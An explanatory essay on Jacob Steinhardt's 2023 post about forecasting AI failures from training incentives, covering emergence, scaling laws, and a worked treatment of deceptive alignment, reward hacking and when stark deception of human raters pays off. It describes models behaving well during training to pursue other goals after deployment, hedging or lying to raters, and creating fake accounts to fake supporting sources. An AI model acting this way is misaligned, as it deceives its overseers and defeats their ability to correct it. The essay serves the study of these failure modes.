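# Steinhardt's "Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization": Predicting AI Failures from Training Incentives

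## Why did Steinhardt think that current trends could not predict AI failures?

"Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization" is an essay on forecasting AI failures. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt published it in February 2023 on his blog, Bounded Regret. He forecasts failures by asking what training encourages. If a behaviour would improve a model's score in training, he argues, researchers should take it seriously as a prediction, even when no existing system behaves that way. Steinhardt put this method into two principles and used them to predict that AI systems would come to mislead the people who supervise them and to choose actions for their long-term consequences.

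Steinhardt is an associate professor of statistics at the University of California, Berkeley. He is also co-founder and chief executive of Transluce, according to the Hertz Foundation's profile *Jacob Steinhardt*. Transluce is a non-profit lab that builds public tools for understanding AI systems. LawZero's biography *Jacob Steinhardt* credits him with the research agenda "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and with MMLU, a widely used test of what models can do.

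A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes these parameters in many small steps. In the simplest case, each step is meant to lower the *training loss*, which measures the model's error on its training data. A language model has to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and its loss on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 means a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 means a loss of about 4.6. The loss has no separate term for skills such as arithmetic or French, so training develops them only because they help with prediction.

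Reinforcement learning trains a model to increase a score instead of reducing an error. The model takes an action, the action receives a *reward*, and training shifts the parameters so that high-scoring actions become more likely. In a board game, the reward can come from the rules. Nobody has a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, so developers use learning from human feedback. They ask people to rate or compare the model's outputs, typically train a second model to predict those judgments, and use its predictions as the reward. This method rewards what raters approve of, so a fluent summary with an error that the rater overlooks earns as much as a correct one. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

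Steinhardt had already warned in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021) that deception becomes more attractive as developers train more models on human ratings, and more feasible as models become more capable. He also granted that the applications of the day seemed far removed from deceptive machines. He therefore needed a reason to take seriously a failure that nobody had yet observed, and he gave one in early 2022 in a series of posts called "More Is Different for AI".

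### Four breaks in the trend

The title of Steinhardt's series, "More Is Different for AI", comes from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that changes in quantity can produce changes in kind. Steinhardt gave examples from physics and other fields. Uranium sustains a nuclear reaction only when there is enough of it, packed densely. Ten thousand cars might clear a highway in fifteen minutes, but twenty thousand might need more than an hour. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), he used *emergence* for any qualitative change that results from an increase in scale, and *phase transition* only for sharp changes.

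Researchers who study complex systems use "emergence" more strictly. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), the term means at least that a system reorganizes so that a new, often smaller description can predict it without the microscopic details. Steinhardt did not try to show that his machine-learning examples meet this standard. He didn't need to, because forecasting is difficult whenever behaviour changes in kind and earlier measurements gave no sign of the change.

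He found four such changes in the history of machine learning. The first came from cheaper storage, since learning from data requires storing it. Warren Weaver proposed statistical translation in 1949, but IBM published its first statistical translation model only in 1988, when the price of a gigabyte was falling from over $100,000 in 1981 to about $9,000 in 1990 (in 2021 dollars). The second came from cheaper computation, which made deep neural networks practical. They do far better than simpler algorithms when they have many resources, though worse when they have few. In machine translation, for instance, they made most of the earlier hand-engineered work obsolete.

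The third change was few-shot learning, a language model's ability to perform a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. OpenAI had not trained GPT-2 (2019) or GPT-3 (2020) specifically to do this. Steinhardt pointed to GPT-3's translation scores, which rise from 5 to 25 BLEU between 100 million and 400 million parameters (BLEU measures the overlap between a machine's translation and a human one, up to 100). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, instead reports "a smooth trend of improvement with model capacity" across all the language pairs. The two descriptions can both be true, since a curve can rise steadily and steeply. Few-shot learning is a good example of emergence but a doubtful example of a phase transition, and the difference matters because a gradual change leaves time to react.

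The fourth example, grokking, is much sharper. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in the missing entries of tables for operations such as division modulo 97, which is arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 96 that wraps around after 96. They trained the network on half the table, with each number replaced by an arbitrary symbol. It got nearly all of its training examples right in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the other entries until about step 100,000, and reached near-perfect accuracy on them by about step 1,000,000. Someone who plotted its accuracy on those entries at step 50,000 and extended the line would have predicted that the network would never generalize.

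The experiment's conditions were very favourable to a late jump, though. The network had two layers and about 400,000 parameters, and the effect appeared when the training data were close to the minimum from which the network could generalize at all. With more data, accuracy on seen and unseen entries tended to rise together. For the most dramatic curve, Power and colleagues also left out weight decay, a technique that pulls parameters towards zero and that had helped generalization most, to emphasize how late the change can come. Grokking proves that a jump can follow a long flat trend, but it is weak evidence about how often that happens in large models.

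Steinhardt also gave some less clear-cut examples, including a 2021 finding by Pan and colleagues that reward hacking, a type of AI failure, sometimes emerges through a phase transition as models grow.

Steinhardt dated his four main cases to around 1995, around 2015, 2020 and 2021. If the gaps keep shrinking, trends will break more and more often, and anyone who extrapolates consistently has to extrapolate this pattern too. He therefore concluded that pure trend extrapolation is "self-defeating" as a tool for predicting the future. In a footnote he admitted that the list is probably affected by selection bias and recency effects, but he expected the point to hold for a carefully curated list and offered to bet on more phase transitions.

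The footnote deserves more weight than he gave it, since the claim about frequency depends on four dates that he picked himself. The items are also hard to count together, because cheap storage and computation changed which methods researchers could use over many years, whereas few-shot learning and grokking are behaviours of particular trained networks. A list limited to either kind of event might show no acceleration. The examples do show that trends in machine learning sometimes break, and that may be enough for the argument about safety. Steinhardt had estimated in 2021 that a new capability takes between six months and five years to go from nascent to ubiquitous, while institutions often need years or decades to respond to a new technology. If a harmful capability follows that schedule, institutions that wait until it shows up in the data will respond too late.

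### Engineering, Philosophy and the choice of anchors

Steinhardt described two camps among people who worry about AI risk. Those who take the Engineering approach start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious or likely to get worse, such as recommender systems with badly chosen objectives. Those who take the Philosophy approach reason about the limit of very advanced systems and are willing to use thought experiments that would be implausible for current ones. The best-known example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an AI that is given the task of making paperclips and turns the whole planet into paperclip factories. Steinhardt came from the Engineering side, and estimated the median machine-learning researcher's sympathy for Philosophy at about 0%. But he argued that Engineering, taken seriously, implies that its own forecasts will fail,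 which gives its adherents a reason to listen to the other camp.

In *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor* (2022), Steinhardt turned this into a forecasting procedure. An *anchor* is a reference class that resembles future AI systems closely enough to support predictions about them. Current machine learning is the obvious anchor, but it misses emergent capabilities. Humans are another. A forecaster can list what people do well and models do badly, and expect models to acquire those abilities eventually. This invites anthropomorphism, which has a poor record in the field. The optimization anchor is used to predict a future system's behavior by working out what an ideal optimizer would do. It leaves out nearly everything known about real neural networks, including that they often generalize in natural ways and that their training dynamics are smooth, and Steinhardt thought this made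 people who rely on it too pessimistic. He valued it because its errors differ from those of the other two anchors.

Good forecasters usually average over several reference classes, so Steinhardt proposed weights of 4 for current machine learning, 3 for complex systems such as brains, economies and ecosystems, and 2 for thought experiments. Everything else got 0.5 or less. Humans got only 0.3, because a single example deserves less trust than a broad class. He also considered it defensible to reverse the ratio between current systems and thought experiments, but not to weight either one five or more times as heavily as the other, as he believed many people implicitly do.

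Steinhardt gave current systems high weight because, as he argued in a later post of the series, experimental findings often survive phase transitions. Researchers discovered adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a network err, in 2013. As far as he knew, these had affected every neural network since, even after the arrival of pretraining and few-shot learning. The finding that more pretraining data reduces the need for task-specific data also held up. He extended this optimism to alignment and suggested that doing what humans want is among the natural ways for a model to generalize. In an *Appendix* to the series, he proposed to test his view by whether machine learning researchers would find, within five years, robust phenomena that survive repeated phase transitions.

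One reader objected that all of Steinhardt's evidence for phase transitions came from Engineering, that it showed at most that such transitions are hard to predict, and that he had given no case of Philosophy predicting better. Steinhardt replied that he had never claimed Philosophy was superior. He thought machine learning defaulted to 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy, and he would advocate something more like 50/50, with 70/30 for himself. His reply corrects the reader about what he claimed but does not supply such a case. Past breaks in trends are a reason to distrust trends, but they do not make thought experiments reliable, and the series contains no track record for them.

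Another reader found it difficult to assign weights without a specific question. Future systems will probably resemble humans in some respects and not in others, and a general score for "humans" might make a forecaster worse at particular questions, much as rating one's overall sympathy for a country might make it harder to answer factual questions about it. Steinhardt largely agreed. He had said himself that the right weight depends on the question, and he defended the list as a quick way to reveal hidden disagreements. That modest use is probably the right one, since the numbers reflect his attitude and cannot be used to calculate anything.

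### Deceptive alignment, worked through

To show what taking a thought experiment seriously involves, Steinhardt chose one he had at first found crazy. It comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They considered trained models that themselves search for actions that score well on some objective, and noted that this objective may differ from the training objective.

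Their toy example is an agent on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and training can modify the agent only after each of the first two. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training changes its objective to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, its objective stays the same and it reaches B in the remaining three. An agent that knows all this, and whose objective covers all five episodes, does best by acting as its trainers intend until training stops. This is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal after deployment.

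Steinhardt (2022), in *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*, gave the general form. At training step $t$ the model takes an action $a_t$. The training process scores it with an extrinsic reward $R_{\text{ext}}$, which the designers chose, and updates the parameters to raise that score. After $T$ steps the developers deploy the model and the updates stop. Now assume that the model is a perfect optimizer of a different, intrinsic reward $R_{\text{int}}$, so that at every step it picks the action that maximizes

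$$\sum_{k \geq 0} \gamma^{k} R_{\text{int}}(a_{t+k}),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If $\gamma$ is near 0, the model takes whichever action has the highest intrinsic reward right now, scores badly on $R_{\text{ext}}$, and training soon turns it into a model that does what the designers reward. If $\gamma$ is near 1, the best plan is to take the extrinsically best action at every training step, which gives the training process nothing to correct, and to switch to the intrinsically best action after deployment. The switch needs no obvious change in the inputs, only some clue that training is over.

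Steinhardt did not say how close to 1 $\gamma$ must be, but a simplified version of the argument gives an answer. If one lapse is enough for training to convert the model permanently, and deployment goes on indefinitely, then waiting beats lapsing at the first step exactly when $\gamma^{T} > 1 - \gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this holds for training runs of up to 458 steps, and a run of a million steps requires a $\gamma$ of about 0.99999. The argument therefore assumes that the model discounts the future very little, as well as that it optimizes perfectly. Hubinger and colleagues' three conditions for deceptive alignment include a related requirement, that the model's objective must extend across parameter updates. The other two are that the model must be able to represent the fact that training selects for a particular objective, and that it must expect the threat of modification to go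 away eventually.

Steinhardt at first disbelieved the story because it requires a model to plan over the long term and understand complex features of its environment, such as the training process, and machine learning in 2022 was bad at both. But both abilities help with a wide variety of tasks, so they could emerge without anyone designing them, and their weakness in 2022 was therefore not a good reason to dismiss the story. He added that emergence alone does not justify predicting whatever one likes.

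He still did not believe the story as written, for four reasons.

1. It is unclear why the model would come to optimize a reward function in the first place. A deceptively aligned model achieves the lowest possible training loss, but so does an aligned one, and which of them training finds depends on its inductive bias, meaning its built-in tendency to arrive at some solutions over others.
2. Reward functions are simpler than policies, and models typically learn them faster. By the time a model can make long-term plans it will already represent the intended reward very well, and one might hope that it mostly uses this representation to earn reward in the straightforward way.
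3. Most agents, humans included, do not maximize any reward function except in a trivial sense. A misaligned model probably won't have an explicit one either.
4. Deceptive alignment is a specific and complex story about the future, and such stories are almost always wrong.

The second reason is the weakest. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between a model that has internalized the training objective and one that merely models it as a fact about its surroundings. Either model could represent the intended reward accurately, and deceptive alignment even requires this, since a model cannot pretend to pursue an objective it does not represent. The first reason is better, but if inductive bias decides the outcome and nobody knows which outcome it favors, then nobody can count on alignment either. Steinhardt acknowledged that his objections made the exact story unlikely without showing that there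 was nothing to worry about, and he still expected something roughly like it, with many of the details different.

Steinhardt drew several research projects from even this vague expectation. Because many models reach low training error but generalize catastrophically, he became more interested in supervising how a model arrives at its outputs, for example by using interpretability methods to examine its internal representations. He doubted that networks would be literal optimizers, but thought they would probably have "drives", comparable to hunger or curiosity in humans, that lead to coherent long-term plans. He wanted researchers to identify these drives and find out how they arise. He also wanted them to test whether larger models generalize worse to unfamiliar situations. The evidence so far suggested that larger models generalize better, but deceptive alignment gives a reason to think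 the trend could reverse, especially in tasks with many possible outputs, such as writing code.

His last proposal came from another thought experiment, in which the researcher Paul Christiano imagines AI systems that build elaborate Potemkin villages for their human overseers. Steinhardt wanted to measure how reward hacking depends on the quality of supervision and the capability of the model. For example, researchers could compare how easily a network fools people who have five seconds, two minutes, or thirty minutes to think. This is the most concrete proposal on the list, and it doesn't require assuming that the model has hidden goals.

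### Fermi's pile

Steinhardt used the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi engineered in Chicago, as a model for handling a dangerous threshold. A uranium pile 56 layers high would do nothing, but one with 57 layers, left unsupervised, would consume itself within two hours and kill everyone nearby. Someone who only watched the smaller piles would have seen no trend that revealed this. Fermi knew from theory and careful monitoring that the pile would become critical between layers 56 and 57, and he knew that cadmium rods inhibit the reaction by absorbing neutrons. With the rods in place, he let the pile go slightly past the threshold, held it at half a watt for several minutes, and shut it down.

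Steinhardt wrote that AI researchers had neither Fermi's understanding of the underlying risk nor his ability to measure it continuously. He thought that they could acquire both by combining thought experiments with well-chosen empirical ones. A year later, he co-authored an attempt at such measurement, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The team worked out the complete algorithm that a small network learns for modular addition, which turns addition into rotation about a circle. They then defined quantities that track the algorithm as it forms inside the network, and found that it grows gradually, while accuracy on unseen examples hardly changes, before the sudden jump in accuracy known as grokking. But they needed the finished algorithm to know what to measure. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers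 still typically derive such measures from a trained network and then apply them to earlier stages of its training, and grokking remains the setting where they have demonstrated the technique most completely.

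## Can training incentives tell us which capabilities will emerge?

Steinhardt's 2022 series gave reasons to expect surprises from larger models, but no way of saying what the surprises would be. In the 2023 post he offered two principles for that purpose:

1. A capability that would lower a model's training loss will probably appear sooner or later, even if today's models show little of it.
2. As models grow and train on more and better data, complex heuristics tend to replace simple ones.

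The first principle rests on scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and to the data and computation that go into training it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues fitted the loss of a language model with $N$ parameters and ample data to

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076},$$

where $N_c$ is a constant. Ten times as many parameters lower the loss by about 16%. Developers therefore know roughly how well a larger model will predict text before they know what it will be able to do.

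A forecast of a model's loss can, in principle, imply that the model will have a certain skill. Suppose no model can get its loss below some value without that skill. If the scaling law predicts a lower loss, a model that reaches the predicted loss must have the skill in some form. In practice nobody knows this value for any interesting skill, so Steinhardt concluded only that a skill models lack is a good candidate to emerge if it would lower the loss.

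Steinhardt gives two caveats in a footnote: the loss might level off above zero, or other capabilities might account for the entire reduction in loss. Architecture also limits which capabilities can emerge. A transformer, the standard design for language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it cannot carry out a computation that needs many more sequential steps than it has layers.

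A forecast of a model's average loss gives almost no information about when a rare skill will emerge. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and that learning arithmetic raises the model's probability for such tokens from 0.01 to 0.9. Its loss on those tokens falls by 4.5, but its average loss falls by only 0.000045. The model could lower its average loss as much by getting slightly better at placing commas.

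### How well the principles fit the past

Steinhardt tested the first principle on emergence that had already happened. His best case is in-context learning, the use of information in the prompt to predict what follows, which includes few-shot learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied it in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An induction head is a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. The team measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models with at least two layers, this measure improved abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed, and the loss curve shows a bump at the same point. The capability did appear at the same time as a drop in loss, but copying a pattern is much simpler than translating a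 language after a few examples.

Steinhardt also named arithmetic and judging whether evidence supports a claim. Both help with prediction because the training text contains sums and arguments.

Steinhardt admitted that the first principle less clearly predicts chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues reported in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that this helps only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion, solved 57% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems when the prompt included worked solutions, up from 18%. Small models often did worse with chain-of-thought reasoning than when they answered directly, because they produced fluent but illogical steps.

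Steinhardt needed the second principle here. Answering directly is a simpler heuristic than reasoning in steps, and a toy calculation shows why the better choice changes with scale. Suppose a problem takes five steps, the model gets each step right with probability $p$, and a direct answer is right 20% of the time. Reasoning in steps succeeds with probability $p^5$, which is 8% when $p$ is 0.6 and 59% when $p$ is 0.9. It overtakes the direct answer at about $p = 0.72$, so the best method changes at a definite point even though accuracy on each step improves gradually.

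People made that switch by writing different prompts. Steinhardt thought that a network could also switch internally, citing the "clean-up" phase that Nanda and colleagues found in grokking. Their network began this phase with both memorized answers and a general algorithm, then training removed the memorized answers and accuracy on unseen examples jumped. This fits the second principle better than the first. Memorization already gave almost perfect predictions on the training data, and weight decay caused the removal, so training loss alone did not decide between the two algorithms.

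### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many sudden jumps in capability come from how researchers score answers. For example, if a ten-token answer counts as correct only when every token is right, and errors are independent, a model with accuracy $p$ on each token gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

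| Accuracy per token | Probability that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

The skill seems to appear suddenly if you plot only the right-hand column, but the left-hand column shows steady improvement. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit on arithmetic, the sharp jumps became smooth curves. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match, and the other requires the model to choose the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced "emergence" in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

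One reply is that the harsh metric is often the one people care about. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. The calculation about reasoning in steps uses the same mathematics as the table, and the jump there matters in practice because it changes which method is worth using.

Other researchers dispute that the choice of metric fully explains emergence. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. Models of different sizes performed about equally well if they had the same loss. On some tests, including MMLU, scores rose above chance only once the loss fell below a threshold, and the pattern held under continuous metrics. This fits the first principle, because performance depended on loss rather than model size.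 But Du and colleagues could locate a threshold only after models had crossed it.

Chance also affects whether a model of a given size learns a skill. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same small models many times with different random seeds, which change details such as the starting parameters. At some sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that hadn't. The share of runs that learned it rose gradually with model size, but a developer who trains only one model of each size would see a jump. The split also appeared under continuous measures, so the choice of scoring method is unlikely to explain it.

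Most of Steinhardt's method does not depend on how this dispute ends. He counts gradual changes as emergence, and any capability that lowers the loss is a candidate, however quickly it develops. Sharpness does matter for his warning that a harmful capability may develop fully soon after its first signs appear. He expected this especially for deception, where he argued that the rewards themselves could produce a sudden jump. A continuous metric can give some earlier warning, since anyone who tracked accuracy per token would have predicted the ten-token answer. But they would have needed to choose the task in advance and know the correct answers. The first principle helps with choosing the task.

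### Does lower loss mean that training will find it?

The alignment researcher Alex Turner criticized a more basic step, the inference from "this would lower the loss" to "training will produce it". He was replying to Evan Hubinger, the first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, in the online discussion of Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming, which is roughly deceptive alignment with the aim of gaining power. As Turner described it, people reason in words about how much loss an algorithm achieves, think up another that sounds as if it would achieve less, and conclude that training has an incentive to pick the second. Turner did not mention Steinhardt, but it is easy to make the same mistake when applying Steinhardt's first principle.

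Turner thought that loss constrains training much less tightly. Developers often stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, to make better use of their computing power. Ordinary training can also miss a better solution that the network is able to represent. In knowledge distillation, a network that learns to copy the outputs of a larger one ends up with substantially lower loss than an equally expressive network that starts from random parameters and trains on the data until it stops improving. Theory also gave little basis for confident claims about what large models will learn. The best guarantee he knew of was an achievement in its field, but it covered only a small digit-recognition network, putting its error below 2.7% when the actual error was 2%.

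Hubinger replied that training obviously pushes models to perform well, but that this is different from pushing them to think about performing well. He suggested fixing the loss at the level expected of powerful future models, then asking which algorithms the network's inductive bias favours among those that reach that loss. Turner first called this somewhat more reasonable, though he believed hardly anyone argued so carefully. He then objected that nobody knows that training selects on such a combination of loss and bias.

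Another participant objected that selecting for low loss is the whole point of training. Turner answered that each update only moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss most steeply from where they are, and asked what "selects for" adds to that description. Carlsmith said he discusses the strength of the pressure in his report, under the name "slack". He added that reasoning about its training can put a model at a disadvantage, because it uses computation the model could have spent on the task.

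Turner's objection is stronger against predictions about algorithms than against predictions about capabilities. Scaling laws describe what ordinary training achieves, including its early stopping and local steps, so a forecast based on them does not assume that training finds the best possible solution. If a model's loss on sums falls far enough, the model can do sums, but the loss does not show whether it uses a general procedure or a patchwork of special rules. Steinhardt defines deception by its effect on the supervisor, with no condition on intent, so his prediction that it will emerge is mostly about capabilities. Planning is harder to describe without making claims about the algorithm.

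### The missing count of misses

All of Steinhardt's test cases were already known when he wrote the post, and he did not look for counterexamples. This makes them weaker evidence for his principle than they seem, because almost every human skill leaves traces in text and would help a model predict that text. A proper test would list skills that current models lack, then record how many emerge and when.

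It would also have to include skills that models never learn. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave an example in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). The internet probably contains lists of large numbers with their two prime factors. A model that could factor any such number immediately would have lower loss on those lists, but nobody expects a language model to learn this. Steinhardt can appeal to his caveat about architecture, but the principle then becomes that models will acquire the loss-reducing skills they are able to learn. Anyone using it needs separate evidence that a skill is learnable, such as an early, clumsy version of it in a current model.

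Steinhardt named two capabilities in advance, deception and optimization, and they are a better test than any of his past cases. But the deception prediction is about reward, while the scaling laws behind the first principle are about pretraining loss (the loss from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text). Steinhardt moves from one to the other with little comment. In late 2026, new figures from the leading companies showed how far apart reward and pretraining loss can be.

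### What the 2026 loss data imply

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that training better predictors is the key to understanding advances in AI. Pachocki proposed loss as a common measure of progress and released figures that companies normally keep secret. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested, before reinforcement learning, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that had been kept out of training. The chart uses log-perplexity, which is the average loss per token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

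The value was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The models assigned the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

Most of the fall in loss is recent. In work for the evaluation organization METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) notes that this factor lies between about four and ten, depending on the fit.

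The cause of the break is uncertain. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) proposes a mundane explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat, and its fall also seems to have sped up in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This favours gw's account for at least part of the break. The measurement is also in doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions the small test sample and a possible failure to correct for a change in how the models divide text into tokens.

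If the faster rate is real and continues, the first principle implies that capabilities that depend on lower loss will arrive sooner. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Reaching that range from 0.76 would take about three years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one. The principle doesn't identify the capabilities that will emerge along the way, and it gives no reason to expect that all of them will be welcome. When the chart appeared, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would come at which loss.

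Techkoll reports that METR researchers have so far found no matching break in two broad measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and METR's own index. Their tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer written reasoning, and that getting better at this can raise scores while the loss barely changes.

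Comparisons between individual models support that explanation. Jared Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend at all on the later stage of reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three, 0.876, but scores only 137. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also points out that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning.

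Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) illustrate the lack of an upper bound in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* by imagining a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model has infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

These comparisons mean that anyone who read the first principle as a claim about pretraining loss would have missed much of the progress between 2023 and 2025. They are compatible with the results of Du and colleagues, who studied models straight after pretraining. The same holds beyond OpenAI. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed loss rises about half as fast as capability at the frontier (95% interval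 35% to 75%).

Steinhardt had already noticed that lower loss does not clearly predict chain-of-thought reasoning, and Pachocki likewise writes that such reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. But it does raise reward when a model trains on problems with checkable answers, so a forecaster who had asked what increases reward would have had good reason to expect more of it. The method can therefore account for the missed progress if the forecaster considers every stage of training. Reward is a less reliable guide than loss to what a model has learned, however, because it depends on somebody's judgment of an answer rather than on the actual next token in a text. A model can raise its reward by getting better at the task or at misleading the judge.

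## Why would models learn to deceive their supervisors, and have they?

Steinhardt defined deception as fooling or manipulating a supervisor instead of doing the task, because this earns an equal or better reward. The definition doesn't require intent, so a model counts as deceptive if training pushes it towards sentences that raters like and those sentences mislead them.

Steinhardt thought that simple forms of deception already existed in early 2023. OpenAI's InstructGPT often began answers with a variant of "There is no single right answer to this question" when there clearly was one. An Anthropic model avoided political questions by saying it was an AI assistant without opinions, although it often gave opinions. ChatGPT often claimed not to know things it did know. The starkest case was Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insisted to a user in 2023 that the year was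 2022 and suggested that the user's phone was malfunctioning.

Steinhardt found it plausible that reward encouraged such behaviour. Raters might mark down an answer that contradicts their beliefs more than one that hedges, and might prefer a model that "revises" an earlier statement to one that admits an error. He did not test this, and noted that human annotators may have written some of the stock phrases. Sydney fits his definition least well, because it told the same user "You are wasting my time and yours", which few raters would reward.

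### Three trends that favour deception

Steinhardt expected worse deception as companies collected more human ratings. Internet text contains plenty of politeness and truth and some flattery, but much less about how to deceive someone outright, for example by working out which sources they are likely to check. A model trained on few ratings has to rely on what it learned from that text, so it tends towards truth or mild deception. More ratings reveal more about the raters' blind spots during training.

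Longer dialogues give a model more ways to deceive a rater. In a short exchange it can only use what works on the average person, but over a long one it can infer the rater's politics, background and fears, and adapt to them.

The last trend is that models can take a wider range of actions. A chatbot can omit facts, state falsehoods or flatter, but it cannot change what a rater finds when checking its answer. Suppose raters reward answers that agree with them and cite an outside source. If the raters are wrong, a model with internet access might get the most reward by creating fake accounts on a question-and-answer site, posting the raters' mistaken answer there and linking to it.

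### When deception pays

Steinhardt expected *stark* deception to appear suddenly. He meant behaviour that, once recognized, nobody could explain as a mistake or general agreeableness. This includes fake accounts but not flattery. Raters penalize stark deception heavily when they catch it, so a model benefits from it only if they rarely catch it.

Let $h$ be the rating for honest work, $d$ the rating for deception that raters miss, and $c$ the rating for deception that they catch. If deception succeeds with probability $p$, it earns $pd + (1-p)c$ on average. This is more than $h$ when

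$$p > \frac{h-c}{d-c}.$$

On a scale from 1 to 7, Steinhardt supposed that $h = 6$, $d = 6.5$ and $c = 1$, which gives a threshold of 91%. A model that could succeed 90% of the time would never try stark deception, and a model that could succeed 92% of the time always would. The threshold depends heavily on the ratings:

| Honest work ($h$) | Missed deception ($d$) | Caught deception ($c$) | Success rate at which deception pays |
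|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.5 | 1 | 91% |
| 6 | 6.5 | 4 | 80% |
| 5 | 6.5 | 1 | 73% |

Deception therefore pays sooner if raters are lenient about what they catch, or if honest work earns less.

Steinhardt expected the jump to be less than perfectly sharp, because some inputs make deception easier than others. Suppose the model's success rate at deception is spread evenly across inputs, from ten points below its average to ten points above. At an average of 80%, no input passes the 91% threshold. At 85% about a fifth do, and at 90% about 45% do. Deception then rises gradually, but still much faster than the model's skill at it.

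Turner's objection applies to reward as well as to loss. Training may not find the behaviour that gets the most reward. A model that never tries stark deception gets no reward for it. If a model tries it while still clumsy, raters catch the deception and training suppresses it long before its success rate reaches 91%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formula that makes this gap precise. They analyse an idealized form of training that raises the reward $r$ while keeping the model close to its starting point, or base. For a given prompt, the resulting probability of a response $y$ is

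$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes. A response that the base model never gives keeps a probability of zero. If deceptive responses have an advantage of 2 in $\beta r$, training multiplies their odds by about 7.4. That takes deception from 20% of responses to 65%, but from one in a million to only about seven in a million.

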